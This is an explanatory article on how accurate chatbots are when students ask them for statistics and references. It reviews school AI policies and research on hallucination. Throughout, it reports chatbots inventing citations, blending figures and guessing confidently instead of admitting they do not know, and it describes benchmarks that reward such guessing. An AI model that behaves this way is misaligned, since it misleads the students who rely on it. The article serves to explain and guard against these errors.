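# How reliable chatbots are for statistics and references in student research, and what happens when students must verify them

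## What students ask chatbots for, and what it means to verify the answer

A chatbot is a product, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions in conversation, and students now use chatbots to find facts for essays and research papers. A student writing about school meals, for instance, asks one: "What percentage of teenagers skip breakfast?" The reply is a fluent sentence: "According to a 2023 survey by the Norland Health Institute, 31% of teenagers skip breakfast." It contains a number, a year and a source, and the student could paste it into the essay as it stands. (Norland is an invented country, and its institute and survey are inventions too.)

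*As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help* (Altavena, 2026) cites a survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media in which 70% of teens reported using AI for schoolwork, though that figure does not show how many asked for facts. Some students who ask for facts want only a statistic. Others have already written a claim and want a study to support it, so they look for evidence to fit the claim. Students may also ask for five sources on a topic, or for a citation in the format their teacher requires.

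### How a chatbot produces a figure

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model computes a probability for each word or piece of a word that could follow the text so far. The software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Language models are a type of generative AI, which the Department for Education's policy statement for England, *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* (2023), describes as technology for creating new content based on large volumes of training data.

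A chatbot that answers from memory only predicts text. It has no file containing the Norland survey to open. Training gave it a very large set of numerical weights, from which it can often reproduce a fact that appeared many times in the training text. It predicts the "31%" and the name of the institute the same way it predicts the words "according to", and it has not consulted the source it names. Even when the weights encode the figure only weakly, the model can still produce a number that fits the sentence. It could instead reply that it does not know, but models often guess because of how developers train and test them. The training text also ends at some date, so it cannot include a survey published later.

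When a chatbot answers with search, the software around the model sends queries to a search engine and gives the model text from the retrieved pages along with the student's question. The model uses both to write its reply, usually with links the student can open. Search also lets the chatbot use a report published last week. But the model still writes by predicting text, so a sentence in the reply can differ from what the linked page says. Many chatbots search for some questions and not for others, so a student who does not look for links may not notice whether the chatbot searched.

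### The parts of a statistic

A figure such as "31%" means nothing on its own. A complete statistic has a value and unit, a population, a place, a period, a definition of what was counted, and an originating source, which is the body or study that first produced the figure.

Suppose the Norland survey is real. According to its report, the institute questioned pupils aged 15 to 17 at public schools in the capital in March 2023, and 31% of them had eaten no breakfast on at least three of the previous five school days. Each sentence in the right-hand column below keeps the number 31 but gets one other detail wrong.

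| Part | In the survey report | Right value, wrong part |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Per cent of pupils | "Breakfast-skipping has risen by 31%" |
| Population | Pupils aged 15 to 17 at public schools | "31% of children in the capital skip breakfast" |
| Place | The capital | "31% of Norland's 15-to-17-year-olds skip breakfast" |
| Period | March 2023 | "31% skip breakfast today", in an essay of 2026 |
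| Definition | No breakfast on at least three of five school days | "31% never eat breakfast" |
| Originating source | Norland Health Institute | "31%, according to research by the *Norland Times*" |

The chatbot's original sentence gives the right value, year and institute, but it applies the figure to "teenagers" in general, when it describes only pupils at the capital's public schools. It also omits the definition of skipping. A student who searched the report for "31" would find the number, assume the sentence was correct, and hand in a false statement.

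Even careful writers can confuse percentage points with percent. If a share rises from 31% to 34%, it has risen by three percentage points, or by nearly 10%, because three is nearly a tenth of 31. Both descriptions are correct, but a writer who swaps the units misstates the change by a factor of about three.

The originating source matters because it usually includes the other parts, which pages that repeat the statistic often leave out. Altavena's article gives the 70% in half a sentence, which is reasonable in a news story about something else, but a student who wants to know how old the teens were or what Common Sense Media asked them has to go to the survey.

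### The parts of a reference

A reference lets a reader find the same work. For a journal article, it includes the authors, year, title, journal, volume and issue, page range or article number, and an identifier. For an agency report, the publishing body replaces the journal. For a web page that changes, the reference should also include the date the student read it. *Which States Require Schools to Have AI Policies?* (Bushweller, 2025), a running tally in the newspaper *Education Week*, includes a model citation with a blank for the retrieval date. The page first appeared in September 2025 and was last updated in November 2026, so two students who cite it a year apart may be citing different numbers.

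The most common identifier is the DOI (digital object identifier), a string beginning with "10." that a publisher registers for one work. Entering it on the DOI system's website opens the publisher's current page for that work. Medical and biological papers often also have a PubMed identifier, a number assigned to one record in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database. These identifiers make checking quick, because a student can look one up and compare the title that appears with the one in the reference. A made-up DOI often leads nowhere, but a made-up PubMed number is more likely to mislead, because the numbers run roughly in sequence and most of them open a real article on another subject.

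A matching identifier proves that the work exists, but only reading the work can confirm that it contains the 31% figure. Many good sources of statistics, such as government tables, have no DOI, so a missing DOI is not a sign of fabrication.

### Four ways for an answer to fail

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a false or unsupported statement that a chatbot presents as fact. The word is too broad to help a student check an essay, because different errors require different checks.

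A number is wrong if it disagrees with its original source. The value may be incorrect (38% instead of 31%), or it may be correct but given for the wrong population, period or definition, as in the table above.

A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist, even if some of its details are real. For example, a chatbot can cite a paper that nobody wrote, using the name of a real nutrition researcher, a real journal, and a title the researcher might have chosen.

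A garbled reference cites a real work with some wrong details, such as invented co-authors, the wrong year or another paper's DOI. The student can usually correct it by searching for the title.

A claim is unsupported when the source cited for it exists but does not contain the claim. The reference may be correct in every detail, so looking up the DOI will never expose this fault, which makes it the most laborious of the four to catch.

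Wrong numbers and unsupported claims often occur together, but either can occur alone. If the chatbot gives the correct 31% but links to an unrelated page about school buses, the number is right but the claim is unsupported, and a student who reads the page will notice. If the chatbot repeats 13% from a newspaper article that misprinted the figure, and links to that article, the page supports the claim but the number is wrong. A student who checks only the linked page will miss this error.

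### Verifying and judging plausibility

Verifying a statistic means finding its original source and comparing the two part by part. Judging plausibility means asking whether the answer looks right given what one already knows. Students need to be able to judge plausibility, and it is quick, but it catches only visible errors. *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes a teacher training in Charleston, South Carolina, where an AI-generated world map that spelled Mali as "Mail" drew immediate laughter. A wrong percentage has no such visible sign of error. If 31% sounds like a plausible share of teenagers who skip breakfast, so do 24% and 43%, and a student who needs to ask for the figure doesn't know enough to tell which is right.

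Some checks feel like verification but do little more than show that an answer is plausible. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure produces more text from the same model, which isn't independent evidence. Asking a second chatbot is a little better, though two models trained on much the same web pages can make the same mistake. Opening a link shows that the page exists, but not that it supports the answer.

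Mary McVee, a professor of literacy education at the University at Buffalo, recommends that students open the links a chatbot offers and check whether the pages support its answer, because a working link can still lead to a page that gives a different answer. Her advice appears in *What students should check before trusting an AI answer* (2026), a local news summary of a university interview. If the chatbot gives no source, McVee suggests asking for one and using it to find the original material. Students can then verify the answer by comparing it with that material.

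That comparison can end in a match or a mismatch, and sometimes the student finds no original. Failing to find the original does not show that the figure is false, but it leaves the student with no grounds for using it. Some teachers set a verification requirement, a rule that students must check AI-supplied facts against a source and show that they did.

### From bans to supervised use

Such a rule assumes that students may use chatbots, and at first many could not, at least on school equipment. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In January 2023 New York City's public school system, the largest in the United States, banned it from school networks and devices over concerns about safety and accuracy, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After ‘Knee-Jerk’ Ban* (2023). Education Week (2023) attributed the ban to student cheating and reported that Los Angeles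 and other large districts had also blocked the site. New York schools could still request access to ChatGPT, as they could to YouTube, Netflix and other restricted sites, the system's chancellor, David Banks, explained in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*. In that May 2023 essay, Banks dropped the policy and cited as a model a Queens middle school where students put questions to ChatGPT and then researched the accuracy of its answers. By August 2026, Gecker and Bynum reported, a growing number of public schools were encouraging classroom experiments with AI, partly so that students would see its flaws.

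Some school districts have instead restricted students' use of AI. In September 2026, New York City began a one-year moratorium on AI tools for students through eighth grade (ABC News, *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students*, 2026). It also planned twice-yearly AI literacy classes for all its high school students and pilots in which some of them use a handful of AI platforms under an educator's supervision. Los Angeles went further and now uses software to block all generative AI tools on students' school laptops and tablets (Dale, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, 2026). Merod (*A summer of AI bans in schools*, 2026) traces both decisions to campaigns by parents, teachers and community members, amid worries about student data, well-being and whether AI improves learning. Blocking AI on school devices doesn't stop students from using it on their phones, and McVee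 similarly points out that students can find ways to use technology that their schools ban.

Many more states have issued official guidance on AI in schools since 2023. In November of that year only California and Oregon had done so, according to Axios' *How states are guiding schools to think about AI* (2023), which took its count from a research centre that had asked every state. Gecker and Bynum put the number at 37 in August 2026. The Associated Press repeated it as "at least 37" in the New York story that ABC News carried. Neither report gives a source for the count.

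Other counts differ. Playlab, which keeps an online directory of state AI policies, listed 40 states plus Puerto Rico in September 2026. The gap may come partly from dates, since Florida adopted its rules on 16 September, and partly from definition, since the directory includes Tennessee, where a school boards' association wrote the model policy and the state itself has issued no guidance. The Learning Agency's *What States Get Wrong In Their AI Education Guidance* (2026) counted 34 states plus Puerto Rico in January, and criticized the documents for offering many frameworks and glossaries but little usable policy. Ballotpedia's *AI guidance issued by state departments of education*, which covers only documents from those departments, listed 27 states in August 2025. Laws and binding policies are rarer than guidance. Altavena counted at least 13 states with laws about AI in education, and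 in November 2026 Bushweller counted at least 11 with a comprehensive policy. A student who asked a chatbot how many states have rules on AI in schools could get almost any of these numbers, and each would have a real source.

The question hardly arises in Australia, which has a single national document. Its public schools had also started with a ban, which the federal education minister, Jason Clare, said might end once a framework was ready, according to The Educator's *Why the ChatGPT ban in public schools is being reversed*. Education ministers published that framework in October 2023, and the states, territories and non-government schools began to implement it in the first term of 2024. The Australian Department of Education's *2024 Review of the Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools* records that the ministers agreed to review it annually and endorsed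 the 2024 review in June 2025. Individual states still add their own restrictions. The NSW Department of Education's *New rules for schools on AI in take-home HSC assessments* (2026) announced that schools in New South Wales may set only one take-home task for the Higher School Certificate, the state's final school qualification, and it may count for at most 15% of the school-based assessment.

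## Why a chatbot guesses instead of saying it does not know

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains how training and testing lead chatbots to guess when they could decline to answer. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

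Developers train a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, they fit the model to a huge body of text. In post-training, they adjust it to answer questions helpfully and make fewer false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces the guesses, and that the tests used to compare models discourage developers from removing the guesses in post-training.

### Facts that appear only once

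Pretrained models rarely misspell words because the same spellings recur throughout the training text, so models can learn the pattern. Birthdays follow no such pattern and can't be worked out from other facts about a person, so a model can reliably reproduce one only if the training text contained it. Albert Einstein's birthday appears on many pages, while a retired plumber's may appear in only one obituary.

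Kalai and colleagues use this observation to derive a minimum rate at which a language model writes falsehoods. They imagine using the model to sort a set of statements, half of them true and half false but plausible. A statement counts as valid if the model assigns it more than a certain probability. They prove that a model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods, at a rate at least roughly twice its sorting error rate. The factor of two is easiest to see when the model has no information about a person's birthday. It then errs half the time when sorting true dates from false ones, but nearly always when writing a date, since 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

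For facts without a pattern, the bound depends on how many of them are "singletons", which appear exactly once in the training text. Let s be the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples, and let E be the number of possible wrong answers to each question. Then, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, meaning how far its probabilities stray overall from the frequencies in the text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, the two middle terms take off about two percentage points, so the floor is 18% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues give a rounder version: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

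The share of facts that appear only once in the training text sets a minimum for the model's error rate because it indicates how many facts the text leaves out. This reasoning uses an estimator due to Alan Turing, in which the share of things seen once in a sample estimates the chance that the next one will be new. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to meet more unfamiliar ones. Similarly, a text with many birthdays that appear only once implies that many more are missing. Asked for a missing birthday, a model will still produce a date because the text it was fitted to usually answers such questions with one.

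A survey percentage that one agency printed in one report is a lot like the plumber's birthday.

The proof assumes that the training text has no errors. Real text has many, and models copy some of them, so the true error rate may be higher. But the bound applies only to the pretrained model. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, though it would fit the training text badly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the paper, rejects the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

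### How scoring rewards guessing

Post-training could therefore remove most of these guesses. But developers judge their progress by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave it partial credit, but could give more to a fairly good answer that contained a falsehood.

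Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or for declining to answer. A model with a 10% chance of guessing each figure correctly would score about ten points by guessing on 100 questions, while making about 90 false statements. A model that declined all 100 would score zero and rank below it.

Deducting points for wrong answers can make guessing a worse choice than saying "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which simplifies to (p − t)/(1 − t). This is positive only when p is greater than t, so a chatbot whose chance of being right is below the threshold scores better on average by saying it does not know.

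| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score, 10% sure | Expected score, 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) Some school exams have penalized wrong answers in this way, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt such penalties and state them in the question, so that a model can adjust to the penalty as a student does.

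A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything and got over three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer far more often and made many fewer errors, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

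The researchers also tested a simple remedy on four models. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. The published scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of all questions to about 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Most people who wanted facts would accept that change, but a leaderboard based on accuracy would give the model a lower score. When the question stated how it would be scored, the remedy raised scores under every penalty tested, including no penalty.

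Telling the models the penalty didn't stop them from being overconfident, though. When each error lost three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by never answering. A student shouldn't expect too much from adding "only answer if you are sure" to a question.

### What the argument leaves open

The singleton account does not explain fabricated references well. Scholars advertise their work, so a typical paper appears in many places, and the bound predicts few errors. Kalai and colleagues concede that references have still been a prominent source of hallucinations, and suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database would. Search does not remove the incentive to guess, since a test that gives no credit for declining to answer still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

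The argument about scoring explains why guessing is rewarded, but not how much of the guessing in today's chatbots comes from benchmarks or whether a better reward would be enough to stop it. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, with a reward that penalized errors and gave zero for declining, and found no consistent gain. With a separate checker that decided whether to release each answer, the system did better on one set of trivia questions. It answered 30.9% of them instead of 20.2%, and the share of those answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, the system with the checker still scored worse than it would have by declining every question. Each run that trained the model with rewards used only 504 questions, so the failure of those runs is weak evidence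 about what a large laboratory could achieve.

### Facts that are stored but out of reach

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, it has often stored the right fact, contrary to what the birthday example suggests. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, with two wordings in each direction, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model had to get each of the four right in more than half of its attempts.

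GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25–33% of them when they answered immediately. When the models wrote out intermediate steps before answering ("thinking"), they recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly. The best models had stored nearly as many obscure facts as popular ones, but their recall of the obscure facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower.

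Rarity therefore causes errors in two ways, and the singleton bound describes only one of them. For well-documented facts, the larger problem now seems to be retrieval, and a student may get the right answer by rewording the question or choosing a mode that reasons for longer. This may not hold for statistics in general. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to favour it as training text, and they left out facts that change over time, as most official statistics do. A percentage from a little-read agency report may well be missing from the model altogether.

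In both kinds of failure, the model could still say that it does not know. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked inside ten small open models to see why they answer anyway. They used questions that have no definite answer or that lack the information needed to answer them. Just before a model begins a reply, it has a score for every possible first word. The researchers compared the highest score for an opening that leads into an answer, such as "According to", with the highest score for one that declines, such as "I don't know". On average, the answering opening scored higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions, although the scores as a whole distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance.

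They then located the parts of each model that drove the choice between answering and declining, typically about 5% of its components. Models process text in successive layers. Components that promote answering tended to act in the earlier layers, while those that promote declining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the outcome. The models still answered some unanswerable questions when the declining components were amplified a thousandfold, whereas amplifying the answering components tenfold nearly eliminated needless refusals. A small program that read these components directly made the right choice 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more than the models themselves. In these models, at least, the information needed to decline was often present but unused. The study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, which are most of what students ask.

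### Measuring how often models guess

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark that penalizes errors, citing Kalai and colleagues' argument. At launch it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. Models answer from memory and are told to decline unless they are confident. For example, models must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The right answer is 24.8; "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as wrong.

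The benchmark reports accuracy, which is right answers divided by all questions, and a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct (wrong, partially correct or declined). Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 10, its accuracy is 60% and its hallucination rate is 75% (30 out of 40). But of the 90 answers a student would see, 30 are wrong, or one in three. The table compares this invented model with two others.

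| Right / wrong / declined | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong among answers given | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 60% | 75% | 33% | 30 |
| 40 / 5 / 55 | 40% | 8% | 11% | 35 |
| 95 / 5 / 0 | 95% | 100% | 5% | 90 |

The hallucination rate measures what a model does when it lacks the right answer, but it is easy to misquote as the share of answers that are false. This is why the model in the last row can have the worst possible rate and still give the most trustworthy answers.

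Artificial Analysis' results page for the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, showed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model at the start of November 2026, with 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 4% or 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1's net score was 46, which implies that it got about 22% wrong and had a hallucination rate of nearly 70%. Per hundred questions, it gave about nine more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Roughly a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with about 7% of Gemini 4 Carbon's.

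Scores have risen quickly. In November 2025 the best net score was 4.8, and only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero. Version 1.1 is harder because it drops questions that had become too easy, yet its leading score is far higher than the earlier best.

These figures are not error rates for everyday use. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and tested them on leading models to make sure they were difficult. A student who asks for the population of France is much more likely to get a correct answer. However, the instruction to decline when unsure probably makes the models look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use, since few students include one.

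### Easy questions, asked more than once

In November 2026, Google DeepMind tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and each model attempted them repeatedly.

The top five models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when a family of question variants counted only if the model got every variant right on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at just over 92%, according to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. These five models could solve every family at least some of the time, but not consistently. Weaker models dropped much further, and the widest gap between what a model could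 solve and what it solved every time was 80 percentage points.

Although the questions are easy for people, they are not a random sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one model had failed in four attempts. Misread images account for 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the 544 questions include an image. A student who types a plain factual question should therefore get fewer wrong answers than these scores suggest.

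Still, a chatbot can give a different answer when asked the same question again, and a student who asks once sees only one answer. At 97% accuracy, if each of 30 students in a class asks one such question, about one will get a wrong answer, with nothing to show which. If a classmate asks the same question and gets the right answer, that doesn't show that the chatbot is reliable on it.

Asking the same question in a new conversation can expose a guess, as it did with the three birthdays. Matching answers are weaker evidence that the chatbot is right, because a model can make the same mistake every time. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, about a quarter of the answers GPT-5 gave when its two attempts agreed were wrong.

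## Which statistics chatbots get wrong from memory

General tests such as AA-Omniscience mix statistics with many other kinds of fact. A few researchers have tested models only on official figures, without search, and found that recall varies widely. Some models can give the US unemployment rate almost exactly for any quarter since 1990, but even strong models get most Nigerian health statistics wrong.

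### The same questions about three countries

Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, tested eight models on 100 questions about national statistics, mostly on population and health, such as the total fertility rate (the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates). Native speakers of Nigerian languages at Obafemi Awolowo University wrote the questions. The researchers asked each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria, for a total of 1,500 questions per model. They checked the answers against each country's official statistics.

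A model can get a Nigerian statistic wrong because it handles Yorùbá badly, or because it can't produce the figure in any language. Varying the language and the country separately shows which matters more. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the eight models.

| Country asked about | English | Nigerian Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 11.2 |
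| United Kingdom | 49.2 | 44.9 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| United States | 50.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 33.5 | 26.6 |

In English, the models scored about 30 percentage points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about Britain and the United States. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered scores by only nine points on Nigerian questions, but by more than 20 on British and American ones, where scores started higher and had more room to fall. Letting the models reply in English to questions asked in a Nigerian language changed the average score by less than two points. Most of the failures on Nigeria therefore come from missing figures rather than from trouble with the language.

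These averages include some weak models. The three strongest, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, scored 66–79% on British and American figures in English, but only 28% or 29% on Nigerian figures. No model scored above 31% on Nigerian figures in any language. Two small models that developers had adapted to African languages scored 15% and 11% on Nigerian figures in English, so the adaptation had not given them the figures.

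Afolabi and colleagues put 6,689 English questions about all 54 African countries to Claude Opus 5. It correctly answered 98% of the questions on politics and 96% of those on culture, but only 26% of those on statistics. A student who tests a chatbot by asking for Kenya's capital and president could easily conclude that its answers about Kenya are reliable, and then trust the infant mortality rate it gives.

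### Why a public figure can be missing from a model

Every figure in the test is public, but Afolabi and colleagues think the models lack many of them because the figures appear in tables inside PDF reports, while training text is mostly running prose. A survey report may contain hundreds of percentages, but journalists quote only two or three, so the rest rarely appear in prose.

Limited evidence suggests that the models' poor results on Nigerian figures are not mainly due to the figures being too new. Most of the figures come from a 2024 survey, on which the models were correct 8.6% of the time. They did only slightly better on Nigeria's 2006 census, at 9.2%, though only three questions draw on that census.

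The explanation about tables is plausible, but Afolabi and colleagues did not test it directly. British and American agencies also publish their figures in tables, so the explanation works only if other writers repeat those figures in sentences more often than they repeat Nigerian ones. The amount of text about a country can't fully explain the scores either, because far more online text is about the US than the UK, and the models scored about the same on both. The researchers expect that letting a model look up figures in official tables would help more than further training on general text.

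The researchers counted refusals and blank replies as wrong, so an accuracy of 20% does not mean that 80% of the replies contained a false number. They do not report how many refusals and blanks there were. They also told the models to reply with only the answer, whereas in an ordinary conversation a chatbot has more room to say that it is unsure. They allowed for rounding, but otherwise counted a near miss the same as a wild guess. Of the 100 Nigerian questions, 81 draw on a single survey report, so a model that had learned the figures in that report would have scored far better.

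### Earlier evidence on countries

Older models also showed a gap between countries. In *WorldBench*, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, such as unemployment and access to electricity, in about 200 countries. They calculated the error as the difference between the model's answer and the World Bank figure, divided by the larger of the two. If a country's unemployment rate is 6% and the model answers 9%, the error is 3/9, or 0.33. The average error was about 0.32 for North America and for Europe and Central Asia, and roughly one and a half times as large for Sub-Saharan Africa. All 20 models did worse on some regions than on others.

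Some of those models cited the World Bank for figures that did not match the World Bank's own data, so a citation to a respected agency does not show that the number came from there.

These models are now very old, and the better ones had much smaller errors than the average. But the regional pattern has lasted. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of facts from Wikipedia, models of every family and size still did worst on African and Asian content.

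### Numbers compared with other facts

Some of the difficulty comes from the numbers themselves, whatever the country. In *DefAn*, Rahman, Usman and colleagues (2024) found that six older models did much worse when asked for specific numbers, including Australian census figures, than for people, places or dates.

*LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) found a similar split within the United States. It tested models on 14,782 questions about 526 counties, drawn from census data, local news and local Reddit groups. Answering from memory, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 52.5% of the non-numerical questions right but only 12.8% of the numerical ones, such as those about a county's median household income. Stricter scoring of numbers explains part of the gap. A number had to fall within 2% of the official value, so if a county's unemployment rate was 4.0%, an answer of 4.1% was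 marked wrong. An AI grader judged the other answers by their meaning.

Afolabi and colleagues repeat two higher figures from the paper's summary, 56.8% and 15.5%, beside their own results. Both figures come from versions of the models that could search the web, but the comparison leaves this out. Students make the same kind of mistake when they copy a percentage without its definition.

On numerical questions too, models with the same accuracy gave very different amounts of false information. GPT-4o replied to 39.8% of the questions and GPT-4.1 to all of them, yet both had an accuracy score of 6.2%. If both scores are shares of all the questions, GPT-4.1 gave about 94 wrong numbers per hundred questions and GPT-4o about 34. Almost all the later models in the test replied to at least three quarters of the questions, and most to more than 90%.

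### Close recall of some economic figures and poor recall of others

Researchers can use economic data to see how chatbots get numbers wrong, because agencies publish the same series for decades and keep the earlier versions. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet without search in *Total Recall?*, a US Federal Reserve working paper. The model dates from 2024 and is well behind current ones.

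The researchers asked for quarterly values of four American series going back to the 1940s: the unemployment rate, inflation, real GDP growth and industrial production growth. Inflation here is the change in consumer prices over a year, and real GDP is the economy's total output, adjusted for price changes. The growth rates for GDP and industrial production are annualized, meaning they show how much each would grow in a year if it kept growing at that quarter's pace.

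In early trials, the model often gave a range or no answer, so Crane and colleagues told it to always give a single number. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. The table shows the typical error of those averages in percentage points, measured as root mean square error, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones.

| Decade | Unemployment | Inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
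|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

Rounding to one decimal place would often hide an error of 0.07 points in the unemployment rate, but an error of one point in GDP growth is large, since the American economy grew by only about 2% a year in the 2010s. The model's GDP figures followed recessions and recoveries but missed many of the quarter-to-quarter swings.

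Part of this difference comes from how much each series varies, not from the model's memory. Unemployment usually changes little between quarters, so a model that roughly recalls a year's rate will be nearly right for each quarter, whereas GDP growth can jump by several points. Volatility also complicates the comparison between decades. Less online text discusses the 1950s, but the economy was also more volatile then, and Crane and colleagues caution against attributing the larger errors to missing text alone.

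The model was also less accurate on very recent figures. For most of the series, errors roughly doubled over the year before its training data ended in April 2024. News stories about a quarter appear immediately, but books and academic papers follow months or years later, so the training text contains less about the last few quarters. When the researchers asked about quarters as late as early 2027, the model still gave numbers. Its written reasoning described them as forecasts, but a student who read only the final figure would not know that.

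### How two true figures become a false one

Statistical agencies publish an early estimate of GDP and then revise it, sometimes for years. The press mostly covers the early estimate, while later studies tend to use the revised one. Both end up in chatbots' training text, often without a date to tell them apart.

Suppose Norland's statistical office first reported growth of 2.0% for the second quarter of 2015 and later revised it to 3.0%. Crane and colleagues compared the model's answers for 1980–2019 with both versions of the American data. When they asked for the revised figure, the answers behaved on average like a mixture, with a weight of 0.59 on the revised figure and 0.41 on the first. For Norland, that would give

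0.59 × 3.0 + 0.41 × 2.0 = 2.59, or about 2.6%.

When they asked for the first published figure, the weights were 0.66 on the first figure and 0.34 on the revised one, which would give Norland about 2.3%. The office never published 2.3% or 2.6%. A student who tried to trace the 2.6% would find 2.0% in old news stories and 3.0% in the current table. The weights describe a tendency over 40 years of data, and individual answers vary widely around it.

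The model may also blend figures from neighbouring periods. Suppose Norland's revised growth was 1.0% in the first quarter, 3.0% in the second and 0.2% in the third. A model that gave 50% of the weight to the second quarter and 25% to each of the others would put second-quarter growth at 1.8%, making a strong quarter look ordinary.

To look for such blending, Crane and colleagues told the model to ignore everything after the quarter in question, then checked whether the following quarter influenced its answers anyway. They measured the surprise in that following quarter, meaning the gap between actual growth and what professional forecasters had expected. From 1990 on, excluding the pandemic year of 2020, the model's answers were about 0.16 points higher for each percentage point of surprise, after controlling for the current and earlier quarters. The effect does not appear in the simplest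 version of the test, or over the whole period since 1960 when 2020 is included. Crane and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and it is weaker than their evidence that the model mixes early and revised figures.

### A study that found almost exact recall

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) got much better results from GPT-4o. They wanted to know whether economists can test a model's forecasts on past years, which doesn't work if the model has already memorized the outcomes. They asked it for US economic figures from 1990 to September 2023, requesting the first published value where agencies revise their figures. The average error was 0.03 percentage points for unemployment, 0.04 for inflation and 0.15 for GDP growth.

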